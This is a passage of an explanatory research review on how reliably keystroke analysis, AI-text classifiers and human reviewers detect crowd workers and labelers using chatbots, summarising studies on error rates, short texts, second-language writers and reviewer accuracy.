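Software can generate keystrokes with human-looking timing. Mehta and colleagues forged typing records using statistics on people's real typing, and two of their three detectors misjudged 93 to 97% of them. After the researchers added forgeries to the training data, both detectors caught every one. The attack never worked on the third detector, a neural network that follows the order of keystrokes instead of averaging them. The researchers warn that none of this protects against a different kind of forgery, and a requester can't train a detector on forgeries made by an unknown method.

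Condrey argues that pauses tied to the content are harder to fake than a general typing rhythm, because a forger would need to know where a real writer would hesitate. This is plausible, but a forger can in principle make the same calculations about a text's difficulty as a detector, so checking for these pauses may make imitation harder without ruling it out.

Few workers seemed to be disguising their typing in mid-2025. Xu and Malkin found nothing suspicious in their participants' keystroke timings and no relevant tools when they searched the web, though they expected that this could change. Ordinary paraphrasing needs no special software and already makes the detectors much less accurate. A worker who copies only a chatbot's preference and writes the justification unaided doesn't need to fake the typing rhythm of someone composing text, because they really are composing it.

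### Whom these methods misread

In one of the datasets that Mehta and colleagues used, the "assisted" typing consists of people retyping texts they had written themselves. A detector trained on that data learns to flag anyone who drafts a justification on paper or in another program and then types it in, even if they wrote it without AI.

Fast typists who plan a sentence before they start it make few corrections, so a detector may wrongly flag them, as happened to the two honest writers in Crossley and colleagues' test. For other workers, it is less clear whether a detector would flag honest writing or miss copying. People writing in a second language pause to search for words, and people with motor impairments may type slowly and irregularly. Condrey warns that such pauses can look like composition even when the person is copying, so a detector may miss the copying. But a model trained mostly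 on fluent typists of English has little basis for judging these workers either way. With screen readers, eye-gaze systems and switch devices, the timing may reflect the equipment more than the writer's thinking.

Condrey suggests first recording a personal baseline for each worker, and using other forms of verification for people whose devices make keystroke timing meaningless. According to Condrey's summary, Jiang and colleagues found that such detectors performed almost equally well across demographic groups in large writing assessments, apart from a small difference by gender.

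Flagging slow finishers instead of fast ones carries a similar risk. A requester who did so because they took Xu and Malkin's medians as proof that AI users are slow would also flag people who read in a second language or use a screen reader.

The paste log has already caught most of the workers who paste, so rhythm analysis mainly helps with those who typed everything. AI use is presumably rarer among them, so even a low error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such workers had retyped or reworded a chatbot's answers, and the detector caught all 20. If it misjudged 5% of honest writing, as the best model did in the Korean study, it would also flag 49 honest people, and fewer than a third of its flags would be right. At the 1.3% error rate that Crossley and colleagues' test implies, it would flag 13 honest people, and about 60% of its flags would be right.

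## How reliable are AI-text classifiers on workers' writing?

Unlike keystroke analysis, an AI-text classifier doesn't require a log of the typing, so a requester can run one on finished answers that someone else collected years ago. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, only five of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their data had used an automated detector. The best commercial detectors now catch almost all long texts written entirely by a model. Velutharambath and colleagues think that reliable detection of AI-assisted answers is not yet feasible, which is too pessimistic for those texts but closer to the truth for labeling work, where answers are short and often partly human.

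### Two ways to score a text

Developers build a trained classifier by training a neural network to tell apart texts labeled as written by people or by models. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tested three detectors in June 2026, Pangram's makers also use "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and training it on more like them. A trained classifier can pick up any difference between the human and model texts it learns from, even one unrelated to AI, and it may do badly on kinds of writing it has never seen.

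Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the ones before it. Generated text tends to consist of high-probability tokens, while people's choices are less predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of token i and N is the number of tokens. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely options.

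Perplexity also depends on the kind of text. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured its logarithm, called entropy, for Czech texts. Human texts from a national corpus averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's counterparts averaged 2.14. But thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, so a threshold that works well on the corpus would flag many human-written abstracts. Newer methods are meant to correct for this. Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two related models, and Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with others that the model might have generated.

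### Choosing a threshold

With either design, the error rates depend on the threshold for a flag. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured how three commercial detectors trade missed cases against false accusations. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and product reviews, and had four models write matching ones. Then they set a maximum false positive rate and counted how many AI texts each detector missed. These are the results for texts by Claude Opus 4:

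| Highest false positive rate allowed | Missed by Pangram | Missed by Originality.ai | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

A requester who uses Originality.ai and wants to falsely flag fewer than 1 in 100 honest texts will miss more AI-generated ones. GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the only way to get it below 0.5% was to flag nothing. The researchers set the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure errors, so the detectors would probably do slightly worse on new texts.

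Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", so the requester sets a threshold by deciding how to treat "Mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT when only "AI" counted. Counting GPTZero's "Mixed" verdicts and accepting lower confidence raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

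### A classifier built for one task

Veselovsky and colleagues ran the first well-known test of AI-text classifiers on crowd workers' writing around June 1, 2023. They paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarize an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in about 100 words, and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. Off-the-shelf detectors did poorly on this kind of text. GPTZero recognized only six of ten summaries that the researchers generated with ChatGPT.

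The researchers trained their own classifier. Their human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from an earlier study that used the same task. Those summaries were certainly human because they were written before ChatGPT existed. For the AI examples, they had ChatGPT write 320 summaries, using the workers' instructions as the prompt. The classifier correctly labeled 99% of the summaries held back for testing. When the researchers held back whole abstracts, so that the classifier had never seen a summary of the same text, it was still right 97% of the time.

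The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely AI than human, but only 15 (33%) when the researchers required a probability of at least 98%. Their published range of 33–46% reflects these two thresholds. The statistical uncertainty is larger because there were so few summaries, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

The researchers used the keystroke log to check the classifier, which used only the text. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. The classifier labeled the other five human, but this is weak evidence for the low false positive rate the researchers inferred from it, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of honest summaries would still clear all five about one time in twenty. The pasted summaries are better evidence. Many workers had pasted pieces of the original abstract, which doesn't require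 AI. Of the 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, the classifier labeled 10 AI-written, as one would expect if the pasted text came from a chatbot.

Four to six weeks later, the team repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, they report three estimates of AI use:

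| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count summaries with an AI probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Average the probabilities after calibrating them | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Correct the count for the classifier's known error rates | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

All three estimates come from the same classifier, so their close agreement doesn't establish that they are accurate. If workers edited ChatGPT's answers or prompted it in ways the training examples didn't cover, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

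Comparing the classifier's results with whether workers pasted text gives more independent support for its reliability. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries into which workers had pasted text and only 9% (about seven) of the others. Some of the workers who submitted those seven may have retyped a chatbot's answer. But if others wrote their own summaries, the classifier's false positive rate on real workers was well above the roughly 1% that its test results suggest.

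The team then assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task to test ways of reducing AI use. Asking workers directly not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image cut the classifier's estimate of AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request to use their own words made no significant difference. The researchers also identified 31 workers from strong signs of AI use, such as pasted text from ChatGPT's interface, and only 11 of them admitted using it. Workers who admitted AI use finished in 21.9% less time than those who did not, unlike the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's drone survey.

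Few requesters could copy this method for a new labeling task, because it needs human answers to the same task from before ChatGPT. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) describes an approach that needs only model-written answers to the same questions, which it compares with the workers' answers. This approach detected far more apparent AI use in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones. It also flagged low-quality and irrelevant answers, which may help with cleaning data but makes a flag weaker evidence that a worker used AI.

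### Current detectors on longer text

Off-the-shelf detectors have improved a great deal since GPTZero missed four in ten summaries. In addition to Jabarian and Imas's test, Epoch AI ran three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by published writers, and on passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short prompts. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used scientific peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and AI-generated reviews of the same papers. Peer reviews are closer to a labeler's justification than novels or news stories are, because they give a reasoned judgment of someone else's work, although the reviews in this study averaged around 350 words.

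| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged, Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Human text flagged, Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Human text flagged, Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1.0% | not tested |
| AI text missed, Jabarian and Imas | 1–3% | 0.3–3% | 3–37% |
| AI text missed, Epoch AI | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI text missed, Saha and colleagues | 1–3% | 4% | not tested |

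The rows from Jabarian and Imas use a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover different models or prompts. For the peer reviews, the table shows the harder set, with newer models and more varied prompts.

Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports an even lower overall false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, with 0.004% for English product reviews and 0.23% for recipes. Independent tests are consistent with this but too small to confirm it, because zero errors in 1,992 texts could easily happen even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. Saha and colleagues also warn that the human reviews they used come from a public dataset, which the detectors' makers may have used for training.

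Free and older detectors are less reliable. An open classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human-written passages as AI at the 0.5 threshold. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports a similar spread, with some products clearing every human text and others misclassifying all of them. Open detectors also have trouble with newer models. In the peer-review test, Fast-DetectGPT caught every basic AI review by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but only 72% in the harder set. Binoculars caught 51% of the basic reviews and 22% of the harder set.

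Real texts may be harder than test sets for commercial detectors too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares how Pangram and GPTZero classified published articles. GPTZero classified as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had flagged as AI, but disagreed on only 10 of the 500 that Pangram had classified as human. Because they disagreed on more than a fifth of the flagged articles, at least one of them must be less accurate on newspapers than on test sets. Nobody knows which one was right, but many of the disputed articles were probably part human and part AI.

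### Edited, jointly written and reworded text

Saha and colleagues tested mixed text by telling models to polish human reviews for grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content. Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero labeled 3.4%. For a requester who permits polishing, these labels are false positives, and a rate of about 3% is high when thousands of workers submit answers.

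For a requester who forbids all AI help, the problem is instead missed violations. Pangram labeled 74.7% of the polished reviews human, so most violations would pass. GPTZero labeled only 10.5% human and most of the rest "Mixed". A worker could therefore pass one check and fail the other with the same sentence.

The 3% figure is much lower than the 64 to 80% of lightly edited abstracts that Pangram flagged in the study by Karr and colleagues. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Karr and colleagues asked for better and more human-sounding prose, while Saha and colleagues asked for restraint and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. When Saha and colleagues loosened the prompt, or gave the model the paper under review along with the draft, the model often added its own points, and Pangram labeled around 20% of the results "AI". A labeler could easily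 do the same by pasting the whole task into a chatbot and asking it to tidy up a justification. Grammarly-style edits did not cause a similar rise in false positives.

Saha and colleagues also had models expand the key points of human reviews to about four times the length. Pangram labeled 92.6% of these "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed". The "AI" label reasonably describes the wording, but the main judgments in these reviews were still human.

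Results on reworded text depend on which rewriting tool the researchers used. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a commercial tool designed to avoid detection. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any category and Originality.ai at most 21%, but GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Saha and colleagues used a different tool, and GPTZero still labeled 86.7% of their fully AI-written reviews "AI". Pangram labeled only 44.6% "AI" but another 48.2% "Mixed", so it rarely labeled them human. The open detectors did not catch any of these reviews.

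Honest reviewers who ran a polished review through the same tool as a precaution would have been more likely to be flagged. GPTZero labeled 3% of those reviews "AI" before they went through the tool and 65.6% afterward.

AI text also sometimes evades detectors when the model is asked to imitate a particular writer. When Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of those imitations. A worker who had a model copy the style of their earlier justifications might evade detection as often, though none of these studies tested that.

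### A sentence or two

All of these texts are far longer than a typical justification. A 30-word answer is about 40 tokens, which gives detectors that rely on predictability very little to average over. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, cut encyclopedia articles, news, Amazon reviews and texts by two open models to fixed lengths. For each length, they set a threshold that would flag about 5% of human texts.

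| Length in tokens | AI texts caught by Binoculars | AI texts caught by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 4% |
| 50 | 22% | 10% |
| 100 | 29% | 21% |
| 200 | 59% | 36% |

Log-likelihood is a simple predictability score, closely related to perplexity. Flagging 5% of texts at random would catch 5% of the AI-written ones, so log-likelihood is useless at 10 tokens. At 50 tokens, Binoculars is better than chance, but not by enough to be reliable. If 200 of 1,000 justifications were AI-written, Binoculars would flag about 43 of them and 40 honest ones.

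A threshold set for long texts can flag many more human texts when a requester applies it to short ones. These scores are averages over tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. Suppose a threshold flags 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations from the human mean. At 50 tokens, the scores spread twice as widely, so the same threshold is only 0.82 standard deviations from the mean and flags about 21% of human texts. Results for Binoculars were fairly close to this prediction. Its 200-token threshold flagged 17% of human texts at 50 tokens and 29% at 10.

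Log-likelihood erred in the other direction. Short human texts are less predictable to the model because they provide little context, so the long-text threshold flagged only 1% of them at 10 tokens. It also caught even less AI text.

Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return "insufficient evidence" when its sensitivity (the share of AI-written texts it catches) is too low at a given text length. If the requester requires 80% sensitivity, none of the three detectors they tested would give a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. They estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 27 justifications of 30 words each.

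Other tests of open detectors mostly agree that they do worse on short texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that every detector it tested got worse as essays shrank from 300 words to 50. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT's sensitivity fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words. RADAR, a trained classifier, seemed to improve on short texts, but it flagged 61% of the human-written ones. Binoculars stayed stable at every length in that study, contrary to Janga and Zhan's results. The tests used different texts and models, so a requester can't assume that the better result would hold for labeling work.

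Commercial detectors do better. Jabarian and Imas's collection included about 160 human passages of under 50 words, with AI counterparts from each of the four models. Their published rates imply that Pangram missed 11 of about 650 short AI texts (1.7%) and GPTZero missed 62 (9.5%). Pangram wrongly flagged around 1% of the human texts and GPTZero around 2%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages.

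These are the most encouraging results for labeling, but there are reasons to expect classifiers to do worse in practice. The researchers apparently tuned the thresholds to the texts. For short reviews as a whole, Pangram's best threshold was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a requester who used 0.5 would miss more AI text. Some of the AI texts were also easy to detect. One of the published examples is a model's refusal to write a joke, which no worker would submit. Most of the short passages were reviews and blog posts, which people write casually, whereas a worker explaining why one reply follows the instructions better than another has less room for a personal style.

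### How the text window changed the NeurIPS results

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, used Pangram to check 971 submissions to its position paper track, where authors could use AI only for copyediting and similar changes. The check gives another indication of how Pangram performs on short text, because Pangram divides each document into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags each window to which it assigns a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows flagged.

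With the normal windows, 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or more. The organizers worried that Pangram might flag a whole window because of a few AI-written sentences, so they tried smaller windows. They also tested each window size on ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely.

| Window size | Submissions scoring 90% or more | AI-written test papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 42.7% | 10 of 10 |
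| About 100 words | 12.7% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | not reported | 0 of 10 |

Changing the window cut the share of the same papers that were heavily flagged by more than two thirds. Some of that drop came from missed AI text, since three of the ten test papers also fell below 90%. But if the 42.7% of submissions heavily flagged before the change had all been wholly AI-written, about 30% of submissions should still have been heavily flagged, not 12.7%. Many were probably mixtures of human and AI writing that the large windows didn't separate. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten test papers, all written by ChatGPT.

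The organizers chose the 100-word windows and accepted that some cases would be missed. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and requested evidence of compliance for another 123. They rejected papers scoring 90% or more on the score alone, but for lower scores they required further evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. To check for false positives, they ran Pangram with its normal windows on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, and all scored below 50%.

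The 50-word windows matter most for labeling. In papers written entirely by ChatGPT, Pangram missed an average of 38% of these windows, compared with 1.7% of Jabarian and Imas's short passages. The stricter threshold probably explains part of the gap, and the academic prose and the use of fragments from longer texts may also contribute. A requester checking 50-word justifications at Pangram's usual settings should probably expect a miss rate between these two figures.

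Many labelers write hundreds of justifications. Counting flags across them, as the organizers counted windows, can make up for weak evidence in each one if the errors are independent. But Saha and colleagues point out that one person's style may cause the same error in window after window. A worker whose natural style resembles a model's could collect dozens of false flags.

### Second-language writers

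The best-known evidence that detectors are less reliable on non-native English writing comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written. A fifth of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven.

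Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to low perplexity, meaning that the text is easy for a language model to predict. Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to produce such text because they choose common words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, reports that the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. With those detectors, an honest second-language writer could therefore reduce the chance of being flagged by using AI.

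Later work suggests this may no longer hold everywhere. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the perplexity measurement on the same English essays with a newer model and found the same gap. In Czech, however, second-language writers' essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren. They suggest that a small vocabulary makes text more predictable while grammatical errors make it less so, and that learners have more chances to make errors in Czech because it has many word endings. They then tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against second-language writers. The simplest detector flagged 8.7% of second-language essays and 6.2% of native ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

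*Style as a Confound* tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by second-language writers from before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest predictability scores, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25% and RADAR at 88%. The study had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that the detectors are biased against second-language writers. (One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents.) The extreme rates probably have more to do with thresholds than with the writers' first language. Log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of these manuscripts at its default setting, but when Saha and colleagues set its threshold using older human reviews, it flagged none of the human reviews they tested.

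Detector bias may persist in short answers. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, responded to Liang and colleagues by reporting that its own detector treated native and second-language writers differently only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the result for short texts does not favor that product. Almost every written justification in a labeling task is shorter than 300 words, and many labelers write in a second language. Janga and Zhan's texts were short enough to be relevant, but they did not test second-language writers, and they say that such groups need their own thresholds.

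A requester can get some of the missing evidence by having a sample of workers write justifications under supervision and running the detector on them. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if the detector flags none of 100 justifications written without AI, its false positive rate for those workers could still be as high as 3%.

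## Can human reviewers recognize AI-written submissions?

Some companies pay other workers to check labeling submissions by reading them. These reviewers have a sensitivity and a false positive rate, just as software detectors do, but nobody seems to have measured either. In experiments, most readers have identified AI-written text little better than chance, while a few who regularly write and edit with language models have been right almost every time.

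### The rules for reviewers on OpenAI projects

For a report that 404 Media published on September 22, 2026, Cox obtained internal documents from OpenAI projects and interviewed three contractors. The document that bars reviewers from using AI also includes instructions for catching contractors who use it. The instructions prohibit GPTZero and all other detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because contractors who know the signs can hide them more easily.

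Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI (for example, too many em dashes) and very fast completion. Cox does not say whether this list comes from a document or from the contractors.

The evidence for the dismissals comes mainly from the contractors, who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened all the time and that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

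Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models on projects, that it invests heavily in tools and systems to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone whose AI use it has confirmed. It gave no numbers and did not explain what counts as confirmation. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

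None of this shows how often reviewers are wrong. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", and one told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But those answers are other contractors' opinions about examples that somebody already found suspicious. Reviewers who rely on these signs can also miss bad work done without AI. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes rated at random or picked the worst answer on purpose, and speed is the only sign on the list that could expose this.

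The ban on detectors is partly out of date. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that the best detectors and frontier models now flag almost no human texts of ordinary length as AI-written. The ban is easier to defend when annotators write justifications of only one or two sentences.

### What researchers look for

Academic requesters mostly rely on their own reading too. Velutharambath and colleagues ran their online survey from August 2025 to March 2026 and recruited through social media, mailing lists and emails to authors of recent papers related to crowdsourcing. Of the 155 respondents, 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. These are the signs the 44 named:

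| Sign | Researchers | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 28 | 63.6% |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 | 63.6% |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 | 43.2% |
| High similarity across workers | 14 | 31.8% |
| Markup formatting | 14 | 31.8% |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 13 | 29.5% |
| The worker volunteered that they had used AI | 9 | 20.5% |
| Automated detection tools | 5 | 11.4% |

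The table lists what made researchers suspicious but doesn't measure how often they were right. The other 56 researchers may have had little AI use in their data, or they may have missed it. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had noticed AI use, a higher rate than among those with one or two years. The more experienced researchers may be better at spotting it, but they have probably also run more studies where it could appear.

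Velutharambath and colleagues consider markup formatting, such as the symbols a chatbot uses to make text bold, a relatively clear sign of AI writing. They consider signs in the wording more subjective.

Some independent evidence supports treating similarity between workers' answers as a sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin's drone survey identified suspected AI users by pasting and admissions rather than by writing style. The suspected users' answers were closer to one another in meaning than other participants' answers were (average similarity of 0.535 versus 0.347). However, a reviewer can notice this similarity only by reading many workers' answers to the same question.

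### Two readers compared with the log

Xu and Malkin also checked how well readers' suspicions matched the log. Two researchers separately rated each response on a five-point scale for how likely it was to be AI-written, and an average above 3 counted as suspicion. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .718, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed less about how polished (.629) or detailed (.470) a response was, although those scales were meant to be more objective.

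The readers suspected 17.9% of the responses. The paste rules or the participants' own admissions had already flagged 80.0% of these suspects, but not the other six. The readers also judged 11 flagged participants to be honest. These figures fit together if the readers rated 168 participants:

| | Readers suspected AI | Readers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by paste rules or admission | 24 | 11 | 35 |
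| Not flagged | 6 | 127 | 133 |

On these numbers, the readers caught 69% of the flagged participants and suspected 4.5% of the others. That is encouraging for labeling work because the answers were short. The suspected AI users wrote a median of 31 words on one open-ended question, about the length of a typical justification for a label.

But the flags are not ground truth, and they partly depend on human judgment because the paste rules came from a manual reading of the responses.

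Most of the people whom only the readers suspected were on Prolific, and most of the flagged participants whom the readers missed were on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin attribute this to differences in data quality, but it may reflect the large gap in flags between the two platforms. They suspect that the readers did well mainly because few AI users tried to hide that they used AI, and they recommend human judgment only "for the moment".

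### Why most readers guess badly and a few do not

People have mostly done poorly at recognizing AI-written text in experiments where the researchers know who wrote each text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In another experiment, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Knowing the subject may not help much. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did no better than chance at telling who had written research abstracts.

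*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Readers did significantly better than chance in only two of the 24 results on text. This count understates how well the best readers did, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. Two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy program recognized AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but a study with only two readers could not reach significance by that method.

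*Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023) covers the task most like labeling. People judged whether a person or a model had written answers for an online study, and they were right 76% of the time. The researchers considered this too low to ensure good data.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who were much better at recognizing AI text. They paid freelancers $2 per text to judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. People wrote half of the articles, and models given the same titles wrote the other half. Four of the first five freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. These four flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, and still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

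The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then hired four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did similarly well. On the first 60 articles, the five experienced readers flagged an average of 93% of the AI-written articles and 3.3% of the human-written ones as AI. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

The table shows the expected results if readers with these error rates reviewed 1,000 submissions, 100 of them AI-assisted. We calculated the questionnaire readers' results by assuming they misjudged human and AI answers equally often.

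| Readers | AI-assisted flagged (of 100) | Honest flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers of articles | 57 | 468 | 11% |
| Readers of questionnaire answers | 76 | 216 | 26% |
| Experienced readers of articles | 93 | 30 | 76% |

Flagging at random would give a precision of 10%, so the inexperienced readers would be nearly useless. Reviewers who know that AI use is rare might flag fewer people than readers who see equal numbers of human and AI texts, which would raise their precision but lower their sensitivity.

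The experienced readers knew which words and phrases models overuse, whereas the inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The inexperienced readers also took a neutral tone as evidence of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than models, although people make more mistakes. The length of the texts probably helped the experienced readers as well. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, but they also noticed invented-sounding quotations, formulaic conclusions and a lack of original ideas. A 30-word justification has no quotations and hardly any structure, so reviewers would have fewer of these clues.

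Using AI often does not by itself make someone good at recognizing AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. How often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy. This is compatible with the result from Russell and colleagues, whose inexperienced group included people who used models for tasks other than writing. People may learn the skill from regularly editing a model's prose but not from asking it questions.

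Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Without feedback, participants were wrong more often when they felt more confident, and at the highest confidence level they did worse than chance. Some were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken rule.

Reviewers of labeling work rarely get feedback on their judgments, because they seldom learn for certain who used AI. If they also don't tell the worker why they suspect AI use, the worker can't point out an innocent explanation. A labeling platform could give reviewers practice on texts whose origin it knows, but it would have to update the examples as models change.

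Reviewers may also become less accurate as they tire. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Can Humans Tell?* that readers of news texts improved over their first 15 to 20 judgments and got worse after about 30. The evidence is weak because about 98% of the texts were machine-written and the paper's figures conflict. It gives a median of 12 judgments per person, but its totals of 2,318 judgments and 1,054 people average about two each. Still, anyone who reviews submissions all day reads far more than 30, so a platform would benefit from checking whether its reviewers' accuracy declines.

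### When models avoid their habits and people adopt them

Russell and colleagues also tested whether their experienced readers could recognize AI writing meant to evade detection. They compiled the clues these readers reported using into a guide, then told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using it. The readers' majority vote was right about all 60 articles in that batch, but individual readers' accuracy varied a great deal.

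| Reader | AI articles flagged, ordinary o1-pro | AI articles flagged, o1-pro with the guide | Human articles flagged, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 87% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 0% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 0% |

Reader 3 had caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both even without special instructions. Reader 1 still caught most of the AI articles but wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human ones. Readers were also less sure, giving the lowest possible confidence rating in 15% of their judgments. With one reviewer per submission, the outcome depends on who reviews it, so a requester who wants the reliability of the majority vote has to pay five people to read each text, which cost $10 per article in this study.

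Reader 2, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, struggled when the articles came from a different company's model. This reader missed 20% of the articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch as AI-written. These errors support the OpenAI reviewers' rule against judging by one clue. They also suggest that a fixed list of signs will become less useful as workers switch models.

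One worker's answers can show signs of AI use as a set even when each answer looks human. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026), a model imitated individual respondents from three surveys. Single answers often looked like human prose, but the model varied their length less than people do and tended to answer optional questions that people skipped. A program that compared these patterns with those of five known human respondents reached an average AUC of 0.75, against 0.61 for the best existing text detector in each test. The program's AUC fell to 0.66 when the model was instructed to skip questions and keep its answers short. The study did not test whether human reviewers could spot these patterns, which are easier to count than to notice while reading.

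People have become more likely to use words that models favor, such as "delve", according to work by Yakura and colleagues that Xu and Malkin cite. Such words already mislead experienced readers. When those in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. Contractors who read ChatGPT's replies all day may pick up its phrasing faster than most people. If so, reviewers who rely on word choice would flag more of these contractors' honest work.

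## How well do honeypot items separate people from models?

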